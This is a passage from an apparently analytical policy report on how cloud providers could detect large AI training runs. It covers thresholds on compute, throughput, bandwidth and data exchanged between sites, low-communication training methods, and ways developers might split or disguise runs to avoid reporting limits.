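A more serious limitation is that the language model in the inference test fitted on one server, so the servers exchanged little more than prompts and answers. The largest models do not run this way. At 16-bit precision, for example, Llama 3.1 405B is too big for a server with eight H100s. Scher and Thiergart cite a throughput of 5,000 tokens per second for a group of 16 chips. If the first half of the model's layers is on one server and the second half on another, the first server has to send the second 16,384 two-byte numbers for each token. At that throughput, inference alone would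 generate about 164 MB/s of traffic between the servers, more than 160 times the proposed alarm level.

The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, which is largely inference, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small fraction of the weights. Both may generate much less traffic per unit of computation, so a traffic-based alarm could miss some of the computation in a total that is reportable in California or New York. The experiment did not test scientific simulations, such as weather models, either.

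Sarbakysh and Moskvin's software ran on the machines it was monitoring, and they acknowledge that whoever controls those machines could easily falsify its reports. This is a serious problem when the developer owns the data centre, but less so in a cloud, where the provider can count traffic at its own network switches, outside the customer's control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps as an alternative. These separate devices, vetted by both sides, intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared use. Taps would be harder to circumvent than a byte counter, but they have access to the content of the traffic and need more development.

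### Capping traffic instead of watching it

Scher and Thiergart's figures come from a proposal to make large training runs impractical by physically restricting the network. Chips would be grouped into pods of 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow one to everything outside. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a pod running Llama 3.1 405B needs at most 85 kB/s for its tokens but needs 131 GB/s for training, about 1.5 million times as much.

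They then allowed for training methods that might reduce communication by a factor of 10,000, which leaves 13.1 MB/s, and set the cap about a hundred times lower, at 1 Mbit/s (125 kB/s). They wanted to make training a hundred times slower, which they thought would deter it. They also considered a developer who put different layers of one very large model in different pods. Under this cap, about 12.5 tokens per second could pass between pods, compared with 2.6 million per second when Meta trained Llama.

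A bandwidth cap that strict causes problems for legitimate users. Image and video services might not work at all. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally restores full speed, for example once every 48 hours. Inspectors and cameras would check the switch's position and check that the pod had no other connection.

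The cap is already too low for faster chips. It assumes about 310 tokens per second per chip, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin put current hardware at up to 10,000. A pod of 128 such chips would need about 2.7 MB/s for its tokens, more than twenty times the cap. Their own 1 MB/s limit is also too low, since they estimate that a 72-chip node needs 1.4 MB/s. Compressing the tokens would help, but any cap in bytes per second has to account for the number and speed of the chips it covers.

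Scher and Thiergart took the idea from Kulp and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that manufacturers build the restriction into the hardware. Chips would leave the factory in a small "fixed set", with fast links to one another and no easy way to join a larger network. Inspectors would then not need to keep monitoring a switch. But a fixed set can't include chips already in use, and nobody could enlarge it later if inference needed bigger groups. Restricting the network equipment works with existing chips and is easy to adjust, but a government that left the agreement could remove the restriction just as easily.

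Such caps suit a treaty that bans large training runs. A cloud provider enforcing a reporting law can't impose them on everyone, because most training is legal and far too small to report, but it could make them optional. For example, a chatbot company that uses 1,000 H100s for months will exceed the throughput threshold, and it could avoid repeated inspections by agreeing to a cap on traffic between its groups of chips.

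### Which bandwidth B should measure

For detection, B should be a threshold on measured traffic, and link capacity should serve as a preliminary filter. Training and inference can use identical links, but the traffic between copies of a model differs by several orders of magnitude. Providers already measure traffic between servers for maintenance, and they can count bytes without reading a customer's data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists network bandwidth among the signals that automated classifiers use.

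The table converts the estimates and measurements to traffic per chip, so that groups of different sizes are comparable.

| Job | Basis | Chips in each group | Traffic between groups | Traffic per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 671 billion parameters | Estimate, Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 72 (assumed) | 134 GB/s each way | 1.9 GB/s |
| Training, 405 billion parameters | Estimate, Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 131 GB/s each way | 1.0 GB/s |
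| Training, 8 billion parameters | Measurement, Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 | 2–3 GB/s | 1.0–1.5 GB/s |
| Image generation | Measurement, Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 | 700 kB/s at peak | 350 kB/s |
| Text inference, 671 billion parameters | Estimate, Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 72 | 1.4 MB/s | 20 kB/s |
| Text inference, 70 billion parameters | Measurement, Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 | 10 kB/s | 5 kB/s |
| Text inference, 405 billion parameters | Estimate, Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 85 kB/s | 0.7 kB/s |

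A threshold B of about 10 MB/s per chip would be a hundred times below the lowest training figure and almost thirty times above image generation. This leaves room for error on both sides, unlike a threshold of 1 MB/s for a whole node. Nobody has tested the 10 MB/s threshold on a production cluster, and it may need to change for services that move stored intermediate results between servers.

Averaging bandwidth over a day would solve the problem of loading models. A limit of 10 MB/s would let a chip exchange 864 GB in 24 hours, enough to fill the 80 GB memory of an A100 more than ten times. The provider could still notice training before the day ended, because a chip exchanging 1 GB/s would use up the daily allowance in less than 15 minutes.

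The threshold should apply to traffic between groups of chips large enough to hold a complete copy of a model, such as 128 chips. Applying a B of 10 MB/s to single servers would flag ordinary inference, because Llama 3.1 405B running on two servers sends about 20 MB/s per chip between them. The provider may not know which servers form a group, but it can look for a way to divide the cluster into groups with little traffic between them. Such a division should exist for an inference service but does not exist for an ordinary training run across many groups.

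A developer could train inside a single group without crossing B. But a group of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would take more than six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and more than 60 years to reach 10^26. Larger groups would let a developer train faster without crossing B, so the provider should not make them larger than inference requires.

The model's size cancels out of the formula, so a university training a small model on a few hundred chips produces about as much traffic per chip as a company training one of the world's largest models. B can therefore help a provider identify what kind of job is running, but the provider still needs C and R to judge the job's size.

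## Data exchanged between separate clusters

The bandwidth threshold B works when copies of a model exchange gradients after every training step, but a developer can train one model in several places with far fewer exchanges. Llama 3.1 405B needed about 1 GB/s per chip between its copies. With one exchange every 500 steps, the average would have been 2 MB/s, a fifth of the suggested B of 10 MB/s. If the copies were in different data centres under different accounts, each provider would see a medium-sized job with modest outside traffic.

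D, the threshold for data exchange, is the volume of data that workloads running at the same time may pass to each other before a provider treats them as one run and adds up their compute. Unlike B, which is a rate, D is a total, so even slow traffic crosses it if it continues long enough.

### Deriving D

Seferis and Fist start from the data that a conventional run would exchange and then lower the result to be safe:

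D = model size × number of updates ÷ safety factor

Model size is measured in bytes, and an update is one adjustment of all the model's parameters. The safety factor is meant to be a few powers of ten, but no figure is given for it or for D.

A full set of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B, for example, takes up 0.8 terabytes (TB) at two bytes per parameter. Meta's 16,384 chips held 128 copies of the model, which together processed 16.8 million tokens per update. The usual formula for training compute implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens, so there were roughly 930,000 updates. If the number of updates is rounded up to a million, a site holding one or more copies would send about 800,000 TB, or 800 petabytes (PB), over the whole run.

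A larger model does not always exchange more data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, needed only about 235,000 updates because each one covered more text. At two bytes per parameter, those updates total about 315 PB.

Developers can also split a model's layers between sites, which then exchange intermediate results as well as, or instead of, gradients. Seferis and Fist's formula does not cover this case, but the volume of data is similar. If Llama's layers were divided between two sites, training on 15.6 trillion tokens at about 33 kB per token would transfer about 510 PB in each direction.

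### Training with fewer exchanges

In low-communication training, separate groups of chips work alone most of the time. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, H. The copies drift apart as they train. The sites then work out how far each copy has moved, average those movements and apply the result to the weights they all started from:

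new weights = old weights − step size × average of (old weights − each site's weights)

With a step size of 1, the new weights are the average of the copies, and every site continues from them. The sites exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step, so the total volume falls by a factor of H.

The best-known version is DiLoCo, which a Google DeepMind team published in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the team could leave up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. This is the 500-fold reduction that Seferis and Fist consider. The early experiments were very small by industry standards. Seferis and Fist describe models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each.

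Training across more sites raises the loss, because copies of the model that train on different text move in different directions, and averaging them cancels some of their progress. Charles and colleagues measured this effect in a 2025 study of how DiLoCo scales. Epoch AI estimates from their results that going from one site to eight raised the loss as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run in one cluster. The penalty shrinks as models grow, so a factor of six may be too high for very large ones.

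Developers can further reduce bandwidth by sending less data at each exchange. They can round the numbers to fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and add what they left out to the next exchange. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in fragments while training continues, so chips spend less time waiting. Epoch AI estimates that it needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

### The record so far

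Google has since adapted the method to handle hardware failures. In ordinary training, one broken chip can stop the whole cluster. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the groups no longer wait for one another. A central program collects fragments of the model from whichever groups are ready, merges them and sends the result back.

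The most prominent results for this system come from a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. In the simulation, eight independent groups of chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training. The real experiments used thousands of chips to train models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the models' quality was about the same as with conventional training. The run with the most computation trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. It took about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than a thirtieth of C (10^24).

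Covenant-72B seems to be the largest training run over the ordinary internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants trained the 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and a blockchain scheme rewarded useful contributions. An average round had about 17 contributors, 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication. Rahman gives the total as 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half of C, a twentieth of the EU limit and a two-hundredth of the US limit.

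The model is roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on almost twice as much text in a conventional cluster. It scored higher than Llama 2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). This is good evidence that the method works at 72 billion parameters, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the model was far below the best of 2026.

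Another company, 0G Labs (2026), disputes the record. It announced in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over 1 Gbit/s connections. That model would be larger, but reporting limits depend on how much computation the training used, which cannot be determined from the parameter count alone. In July 2026, Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) still treated the 72-billion-parameter run as the record.

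Companies that link their own data centres have trained much larger models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several sites, at distances the companies have not disclosed. Limits on power and space are pushing others to do the same. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join clusters in different buildings or regions. These companies can afford fast private links, so their runs are weak evidence of what an ordinary connection allows.

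Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle to training over the internet is finding enough chips. It estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in such runs was growing by a factor of about 20 a year, compared with 5 for the largest conventional runs, but was still about a thousand times smaller. To see how far it could grow, Epoch AI looked at two large networks. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's equipment is worth around $30 billion, enough to build a data centre for a run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI concluded that the compute used in internet training could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, but was unlikely to catch up with that of the leading companies this decade.

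A training run over the internet can become reportable without catching up with the leaders. If growth of 20 times a year had continued from Covenant-72B in March 2026, the largest such run would pass the EU limit around March 2027 and the US limit around the end of that year. Growth already seems slower, because that trend would by now have produced a run of more than 4 × 10^24 operations, and none appears to have been published.

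### What D would catch

Covenant-72B reduced communication by far more than the 500-fold reduction that Seferis and Fist analysed. Its sites exchanged results every 30 steps, and Lidin and colleagues say that compression made each exchange more than 146 times smaller. The sites sent one value in 64, using 14 bits for each. The 146-fold saving is relative to four-byte gradients. Relative to the two-byte gradients in the Llama example, compression saves a factor of 73, and exchanging results only every 30 steps brings the total reduction to a factor of about 2,200.

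The table applies these reductions to a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B and compares the result with three possible values of D.

| Communication | Data each site sends | D = 8 PB (safety factor 100) | D = 0.8 PB (factor 1,000) | D = 80 TB (factor 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 800 PB | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| 100 times less (Streaming DiLoCo) | 8 PB | Borderline | Flagged | Flagged |
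| 500 times less (DiLoCo, 2023) | 1.6 PB | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| 2,200 times less (as in Covenant-72B) | 0.37 PB | Missed | Missed | Flagged |

A safety factor of 1,000 would have seemed comfortable in 2023, but a threshold set with it would now miss a training run that used published methods. Whoever sets D therefore has to follow the training literature more closely than for the other thresholds. The methods are still changing. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (June 2026), for example, replaces the exact exchange among all sites with an approximate one that only keeps the differences between sites small.

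Lowering D means that more ordinary transfers will exceed it, because developers move large files for many reasons. A hundred saved copies of Llama's weights come to about 80 TB, and a company might send that many to a second site as backups. Lawful training across sites will also exceed D, usually by a wide margin. That is harmless if D is used only to decide which workloads to add together, but it means heavy traffic between sites is not suspicious in itself.

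The definition of D leaves open whether to count data that a workload sends, receives or both. In Covenant-72B, each participant uploaded about 2 GB per round and downloaded updates from about 16 others. A participant who stayed for all of the roughly 5,500 rounds would have sent 11 TB and received about 175 TB. A D of 80 TB would catch that participant only if it included incoming data. Participants exchanged their updates through a commercial storage service, so a provider should measure all data entering or leaving a workload, not just direct traffic between two customers.

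Those volumes also suggest that the connections may have been faster than reported. Lidin and colleagues report an upload limit of 110 megabits per second, but sending 2 GB at that speed would take about 145 seconds, twice as long as the whole communication phase. A limit of 110 megabytes per second would fit the timings better. If they meant megabytes, the run needed connections eight times as fast as stated.

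It is also unclear over what period a provider should add up the traffic. At Meta's pace of 6.2 seconds per step, 930,000 updates take about 67 days, so a D of 0.8 PB averages about 12 TB a day. A provider that compares jobs lasting one day should use the daily figure, since none of them would reach 0.8 PB.

Some training exchanges too little data for any practical D. In reinforcement learning, many sites can generate attempts at a task and send back only text, although they periodically need new copies of the weights. According to Epoch AI, a 2025 project called INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way, and generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training. Seferis and Fist describe a more extreme case in which developers train the experts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combine them at the end, so each site would need to send its weights only once.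 Researchers have done this with small models, but Seferis and Fist knew of no test at the scale of leading ones. If it worked at that scale, they think regulators might need chips that can prove what they have computed.

### Do divided runs stay detectable?

Seferis and Fist think that D will usually be enough. They argue that even a thousandfold reduction leaves a lot of data, and that exchanges at regular intervals form a recognisable pattern. The table supports the point about volume, provided that D is low enough. The argument about patterns is now weaker, because the groups in Google's 2026 experiments exchanged a fragment at every step, leaving no periodic burst to look for. A threshold on total volume avoids this problem because it does not depend on timing.

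They also point out, more convincingly, that each part of a very large run is itself large. If ten sites split a run of 10^26 operations equally, each would perform 10^25, ten times C, and its provider would flag it without knowing about any exchange. D matters most when the parts are small enough to stay below the other thresholds.

In May 2026, Rahman simulated a well-funded developer who owns many small groups of chips and connects them over the internet. Each group stays below 16 H100-equivalents, the strictest proposed threshold for registering hardware. Rahman found that limits on cluster size and internet bandwidth could fail to prevent or reveal a training run at every current reporting limit.

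Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost under $2 million at 10^24 operations, about $31 million at the EU limit of 10^25 and $3.8 billion at the US limit of 10^26, so the last tenfold increase in compute multiplies the cost by more than 120. At 10^26 operations, the model would also be only as good as one from a well-planned conventional run of about 2 × 10^25. Few organisations could spend billions of dollars on chips without attracting attention, so Rahman's result is much more worrying for the EU limit than for the US one.

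The simulation multiplies the total computation by several efficiency factors. Training separately between exchanges wastes about 2% to 10% of the computation, and compression wastes about 1%. Averaging many copies causes the largest loss, leaving between 15% and 90% of the computation useful. The simulation separately lowers the result if limited memory at each site forces the developer to train a model that is too small.

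These factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. Rahman extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Even Covenant-72B used only about a hundredth of the compute of the larger simulated runs. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough text and can keep the operation going for up to two years, although Rahman finds that six months is enough to pass the limits. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10^26. That seems fair for the lower limits, which are only 2 and 20 times the compute of an actual run, but the estimate for 10^26 is much more speculative.

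Rahman's result and Seferis and Fist's apply to different situations, so they do not directly contradict each other. Seferis and Fist consider a developer who rents chips from cloud providers that monitor each job, while Rahman considers one who owns the chips and has no provider monitoring them. But the same weakness would exist in the cloud. A group of 16 H100s running for two years at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10^23 operations, which is below C. Seferis and Fist's procedure for grouping workloads would exclude the group before checking D, unless it had already flagged the group for its bandwidth.

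### A limit on memory

The draft treaty that Rahman tested already covers training spread across small sites in principle. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the servers have more than 25 Gbit/s of combined bandwidth between them, or if they work together on a job. MIRI acknowledged in April 2026 that prohibiting such training does not make the ban enforceable. An inspector who found one small site might be unable to show that it belonged to a larger run.

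MIRI proposes to address this by adding a memory threshold alongside the limit on computing power. A cluster would have to be registered if it had more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, even if its computing power was below 16 H100-equivalents. That is the combined memory of 16 H100s with 80 GB each.

A site's memory limits the size of model it can train, because the site normally has to hold a complete copy of the model along with its gradients and other training data. Some chips have far more memory for their speed than others, so this limit can differ greatly between two sites with the same computing power. To stay under the memory threshold, a developer would have to either train a smaller model, which uses a large amount of compute inefficiently, or divide each copy between sites, which requires more communication.

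Rahman estimates that the change would require about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality and raise the cost of a run at the EU limit by roughly 50%. In an announcement a month earlier, MIRI had estimated that the cost would nearly double. Even the higher cost would not stop a developer with tens of millions of dollars. The need for more sites is probably the more useful effect, because each site needs premises, equipment and staff that might be noticed, and the staff might talk.

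Rahman expects the threshold to burden ordinary users only slightly, since a standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB. Newer servers are closer to the threshold. Rahman lists 192 GB per chip for Nvidia's GB200, so eight such chips would have 1,536 GB, and their speed would be slightly above 16 H100-equivalents. The minimum contribution to Covenant-72B was eight B200s, which are closely related chips, so probably every participant would have had to register. Covenant-72B, the largest real run, therefore did not test training on sites as small as those in the simulation.

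The memory threshold depends on other ways of finding unregistered chips. Rahman recommends three in particular:

- A chip registry would record who owns each chip and when it changes hands. Training across many sites wastes computation and so needs more chips, which makes it harder to gather them unnoticed. But a registry would miss chips sold earlier unless governments could locate them, and most existing chips cannot report their own location.
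- Whistleblower programmes would reward staff who report secret sites. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty in financial cases. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting export violations, but it does not cover unreported training.
- Inspections at short notice could find evidence at one site that leads to the others. The United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections of nuclear facilities a year under an earlier agreement. Inspectors would need to visit suspected sites at about the same time, because newer training methods can continue after losing some of them.

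Rahman rates registries and whistleblowers as highly effective against private developers, but less so against governments, which can protect a secret programme and pressure its staff. He rates monitoring internet traffic lowest against both, since most traffic is encrypted and a site may need no more bandwidth than a household. A cloud provider can monitor traffic better than an internet company because it also knows which chips the traffic comes from and how long they have been running.

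## Combining the thresholds into a detection rule

A provider that has chosen values for C, R, B and D still has to decide what to do about a workload that crosses only some of them. Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms for this. A labelling algorithm looks at each workload separately and estimates whether it might be training. A grouping algorithm then looks for workloads that could be parts of one larger run. Seferis and Fist did not run either algorithm on real or simulated workloads, so they report no measured error rates. They base their argument for the rule on what training requires.

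### Labelling one workload

The labelling algorithm works as follows:

1. The provider looks up the customer's identity and asks what the workload is for.
2. If the customer declares it as training, the provider labels it "training" and stops.
3. Otherwise, the provider calculates the workload's theoretical operations, divides them by its duration to get the throughput, and looks up the bandwidth between its nodes.
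4. If the workload reaches C, R and B, the label is "training".
5. If it reaches only one or two of them, the label is "potentially training".
6. If it reaches none, the label is "non-training".

The provider relies on a customer's declaration only when the customer admits to training, so a false statement cannot clear a workload. Heim and colleagues would give declarations a larger role. In their process, the provider collects one from every customer with enough hardware to train a leading model, checks it with an automated classifier, and follows up when the classifier is unsure. An honest inference company would benefit from declaring its purpose under that process, but not under this rule.

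*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists reliable workload classification as unsolved, partly because hardware, software and training methods keep changing. Seferis and Fist avoid much of this difficulty by accepting a rougher classification. Their algorithm makes three numerical comparisons and does not try to recognise patterns typical of training.

### Grouping a customer's workloads

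The grouping algorithm starts from a customer's identity and a list of that customer's workloads. For every time interval between the earliest start and the latest end, the provider gathers the workloads labelled "potentially training" and examines three kinds of sets:

- **In sequence:** workloads that run one after another.
- **In parallel:** workloads that run at the same time and exchange more than D with each other.
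- **Both:** sets that combine sequential workloads with parallel ones that exchange more than D.

For each set, the provider adds up the operations and divides the sum by the total time to get the throughput. If the sum reaches the legal limit or the throughput reaches R for any set, the provider labels the customer "to-be-inspected", and otherwise "benign".

A provider would have to correct or clarify three details before using this algorithm. Taken literally, it gathers only workloads labelled "potentially training" and omits those labelled "training", including every run the customer had declared. Seferis and Fist's explanation refers to all workloads that could be training, so both labels should count.

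The list also contains only workloads that are running or waiting to run. If a customer submitted each stage of a training run after the previous one had finished, the provider would only ever count one stage at a time. The provider therefore has to keep finished workloads on the list, ideally for the 3.5 years used to derive R.

The last problem is when to inspect. It makes more sense to use the "potentially training" label as a filter, and inspect only the customers whom the grouping algorithm picks out, than to inspect every workload with that label. Seferis and Fist write that these workloads should go to further inspection, but if they all did, the grouping algorithm would be pointless, because it groups only workloads that the provider would already be inspecting.

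### Five invented workloads

The example below uses C = 10^24 operations, R = 9 × 10^17 OP/s, D = 80 TB and the US limit of 10^26 operations. It sets B at 10 MB/s per chip, applied to measured traffic between groups of 128 chips. All five customers rent H100s with 400 Gbit/s links, and none declares anything. Operation counts are theoretical and assume the chips run at their 16-bit peak.

| Workload | Chips and time | Operations | Throughput (OP/s) | Traffic per chip | Thresholds reached | Label |
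|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune | 16 for 3 days | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^16 | None between groups | None | Non-training |
| Weather simulation | 1,200 for 5 days | 5.1 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 50 MB/s | R, B | Potentially training |
| Inference service | 2,000 for 90 days | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^18 | 20 kB/s | C, R | Potentially training |
| Twelve consecutive training runs | 800 for 14 days each | 9.6 × 10^23 each | 7.9 × 10^17 | 1 GB/s | B | Potentially training (each) |
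| Two parallel training clusters | 600 each for 60 days | 3.1 × 10^24 each | 5.9 × 10^17 each | 1 GB/s | C, B | Potentially training (each) |

The traffic figure for the weather simulation is a guess. The other figures are consistent with the earlier estimates for training and inference.

The rule labels none of the workloads "training", although three of the five customers are training models. It labels the fine-tune "non-training", but this mistake is harmless because the fine-tune is at 0.004% of the US limit. A workload below all three thresholds is too small and too slow to matter on its own, which is more accurate than Seferis and Fist's claim that it cannot be training.

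The rule would probably have labeled the Olmo 3.1 run "training". The run was slightly above R and would have reached C after about 11 days, and ordinary training across that many chips should exceed B. The weather simulation would get the same label if it ran for ten days instead of five. Seferis and Fist express "a high degree of certainty" about workloads that reach all three thresholds, which seems too confident because a long simulation can also reach them.

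The grouping algorithm gives these results:

| Workload | Result with the US limit | Cause | Result with the EU limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune | Benign | The provider never gathers it | Benign |
| Weather simulation | To be inspected | Throughput is 1.3 times R | To be inspected |
| Inference service | To be inspected | Throughput is 2.2 times R | To be inspected |
| Twelve consecutive training runs | Benign | The sum is 11% of the limit, and throughput is 0.9 times R | To be inspected |
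| Two parallel training clusters | To be inspected | They exchange 200 TB, and their combined throughput is 1.3 times R | To be inspected |

The EU column uses the limit of 10^25 and the lower R of 9 × 10^16 OP/s that follows from it.

Two of the three US inspections would be false alarms. The third would find a real divided run that had so far used only 6% of the limit. The rule does not need to flag the twelve consecutive runs, because at that pace the customer would take four years to reach 10^26 operations.

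The two parallel clusters show why the rule needs D. Each cluster is below R, so a provider that ignored the data exchanged between them would have judged them separately and flagged neither. Setting D at 0.8 PB would have had the same result, since the clusters exchange only a quarter of that.

Traffic below B never removes a workload from the list, even when it is 500 times lower, as in the inference service. Low traffic can only keep the label at "potentially training", and the grouping algorithm then tests throughput again without using B. A provider could add a step that released workloads with very little traffic. The release level would have to be far below B, because the compression used for Covenant-72B would reduce 1 GB/s per chip to about 450 kB/s. With a release level of 100 kB/s, the provider could release text inference at 20 kB/s, but not an image service that peaked at 350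 kB/s.

### Throughput decides most cases

In the US column, every inspection results from R and none from the total. This is because R is the legal limit divided by 3.5 years, so any set of workloads that reaches the limit in less than 3.5 years must have an average throughput above R. Comparing the total with the legal limit can therefore add inspections only for sets that last longer than 3.5 years.

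Under the EU limit, for example, the twelve runs together pass 10^25 operations during the eleventh run, after almost 21 weeks, but the first run is already above the EU value of R.

The throughput comparison also adds nothing for workloads in sequence, because a sequence can reach R only if at least one workload in it does so alone. Seferis and Fist therefore claim that splitting a workload into consecutive parts makes no difference. This is correct as long as the developer wants the model within 3.5 years.

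The sum is still a useful safeguard in case a provider sets R too high, for example by basing it on the largest models instead of the legal limit. It can also help a provider decide whom to inspect first. The inference service and the weather simulation both exceed R, but the service has used thirty times as many operations.

### Can disguise only add activity?

A customer might try to disguise training as another workload, which Seferis and Fist call masking. Their examples are fake internet traffic that makes training resemble inference, and workloads that imitate physics or climate simulations. They argue that a customer can add other activity to the training but cannot reduce the compute, throughput and bandwidth that training needs, so a workload above a threshold stays above it.

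This argument is convincing for total compute because extra activity takes extra chip time, and the provider counts all the chip time it rents out. The argument holds for throughput because the algorithm uses theoretical operations. If the provider counted measured operations instead, chips that paused or ran slowly would lower the average, even if the customer rented just as many. A provider should therefore not use utilisation data for the throughput comparison, even if the data is good.

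The argument fails for bandwidth because low-communication training reduces the traffic. Developers use such methods for ordinary engineering reasons, so this can happen without any attempt to hide training. The effect on detection is limited, because reaching any one threshold is enough for the "potentially training" label, and a run above C or R keeps that label however little data it sends. The effect is greater for workloads that only B would flag, such as the twelve consecutive runs, and for parallel workloads that the provider can link only through D.

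Masking may also be expensive. Heim and colleagues point out that a workload runs less efficiently the more a customer distorts it, and that the losses might be prohibitive on a run costing tens of millions of dollars.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, object that the scheme depends on each provider classifying its own workloads reliably, so the defence against structuring fails if customers can disguise training as something else. This overstates the problem for flagging, because 1,000 H100s exceed R whatever they are running. But it is a fair objection to the next step, in which an inspector has to distinguish developers from the inference services and simulations that are also flagged. Fake traffic could mislead the inspector, and the additive argument offers no protection against that. Seferis and Fist say little about how an inspection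 would work. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested, which uses chip readings such as power draw and memory use, could help the inspector.

### The five assumptions

Seferis and Fist list five assumptions behind the rule. Each supports a different part of it.

| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model | Parts of a run may be with companies outside the scheme |
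| Providers record hardware, time, traffic and similar data for each workload | Without traffic data, the provider has only C and R and cannot link parallel workloads |
| Providers know who their customers are | The grouping algorithm treats one customer with three accounts as three customers |
| Providers share reports on large workloads with each other or with a regulator | Each provider can group only the workloads on its own machines |
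| Developers want to finish training within about 18 months | A developer who is willing to wait more than 3.5 years can stay below R |

The assumption about time is the safest, because typical runs take only about 100 days, according to Seferis and Fist.

The assumption about records also looks fairly safe for the most important quantities. Heim and colleagues note that providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes bill for it, so a provider should have the figures for D even if it records little about what happens inside the cluster.

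The number of providers is more doubtful. Seferis and Fist consider the exact number unimportant, but it affects how hard it is to divide a run. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part below the legal limit. They assumed that the limit was slightly above the compute used for the largest existing models and that a new model would need ten times as much compute. The argument still applies to a run of 10^27 operations, but two providers could share a run of 1.2 × 10^26 without either reaching 10^26. Each would flag its half, which is sixty times C, but only a combined record would show that the total exceeded the limit.

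Customer identification and shared reports are the weakest assumptions. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warned in 2025 that work on customer identification and workload monitoring was not keeping pace with the risk from low-communication training.

### Workloads that the rule leaves out

The provider never groups workloads that are below C, R and B. This does no harm when the workloads run one after another, but the provider could miss a parallel run made up of many such workloads, like the small clusters that Rahman simulated.

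Whether a workload falls into this gap depends on what B means. Seferis and Fist want B to match the speed of state-of-the-art connectors, which suggests that B measures a link's capacity rather than its traffic. If B were 50 GB/s of capacity, all five workloads in the example would reach it, because they all have 400 Gbit/s links. Even an hour-long test on two servers would count as "potentially training". The inference service would reach all three thresholds and be the only one of the five labelled "training", although it does no training.

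Using capacity would add every workload on fast links to the list, so the grouping algorithm could no longer overlook small parts of a run that used such links. This is another reason to use capacity as a first filter and measured traffic to decide which workloads to label "training".

The algorithm examines every possible set of workloads, so each workload added to the list roughly doubles the number of sets to check. Five workloads form 31 sets, thirty form more than a billion, and 101 form about 2.5 × 10^30, too many for any computer to check.

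Fortunately, a provider doesn't need to check them all. Heim and colleagues observe that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on the size of any single workload, and the same reasoning works for throughput. This suggests a simpler procedure:

1. Add up all the capacity that a customer rents at each moment, without labelling anything. If the total never reaches R, no set of that customer's workloads can reach it, and the provider can stop.
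2. For the remaining customers, measure the data exchanged between each pair of workloads, and link those that exceed D.
3. Treat each connected group as one workload, and compare its total and its throughput with the legal limit and R.

With 101 workloads, there are 5,050 pairs, which are easy to check. The procedure also includes small parallel workloads, because they count towards the customer's total even if each is below every threshold. It can also handle a run in which several sites exchange data only through a central one. Taken literally, the original algorithm might miss such a run, since it refers to workloads that exchange data "with each other".

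The simpler procedure still depends on D. If the parts of a run exchange too little data, the provider will see a customer with a lot of capacity and many apparently unrelated jobs. The procedure would also miss a run split among customers that the provider did not know were connected.

### Adding up across accounts and providers

Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward for a provider to detect a training run split across its own data centres, because it holds all the records. When different providers host the parts, each one sees only its own machines, the volume of data leaving them, and the internet addresses it goes to. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that volumes and addresses might be enough to detect parallel splitting, but that this would probably be difficult unless providers share what they know.

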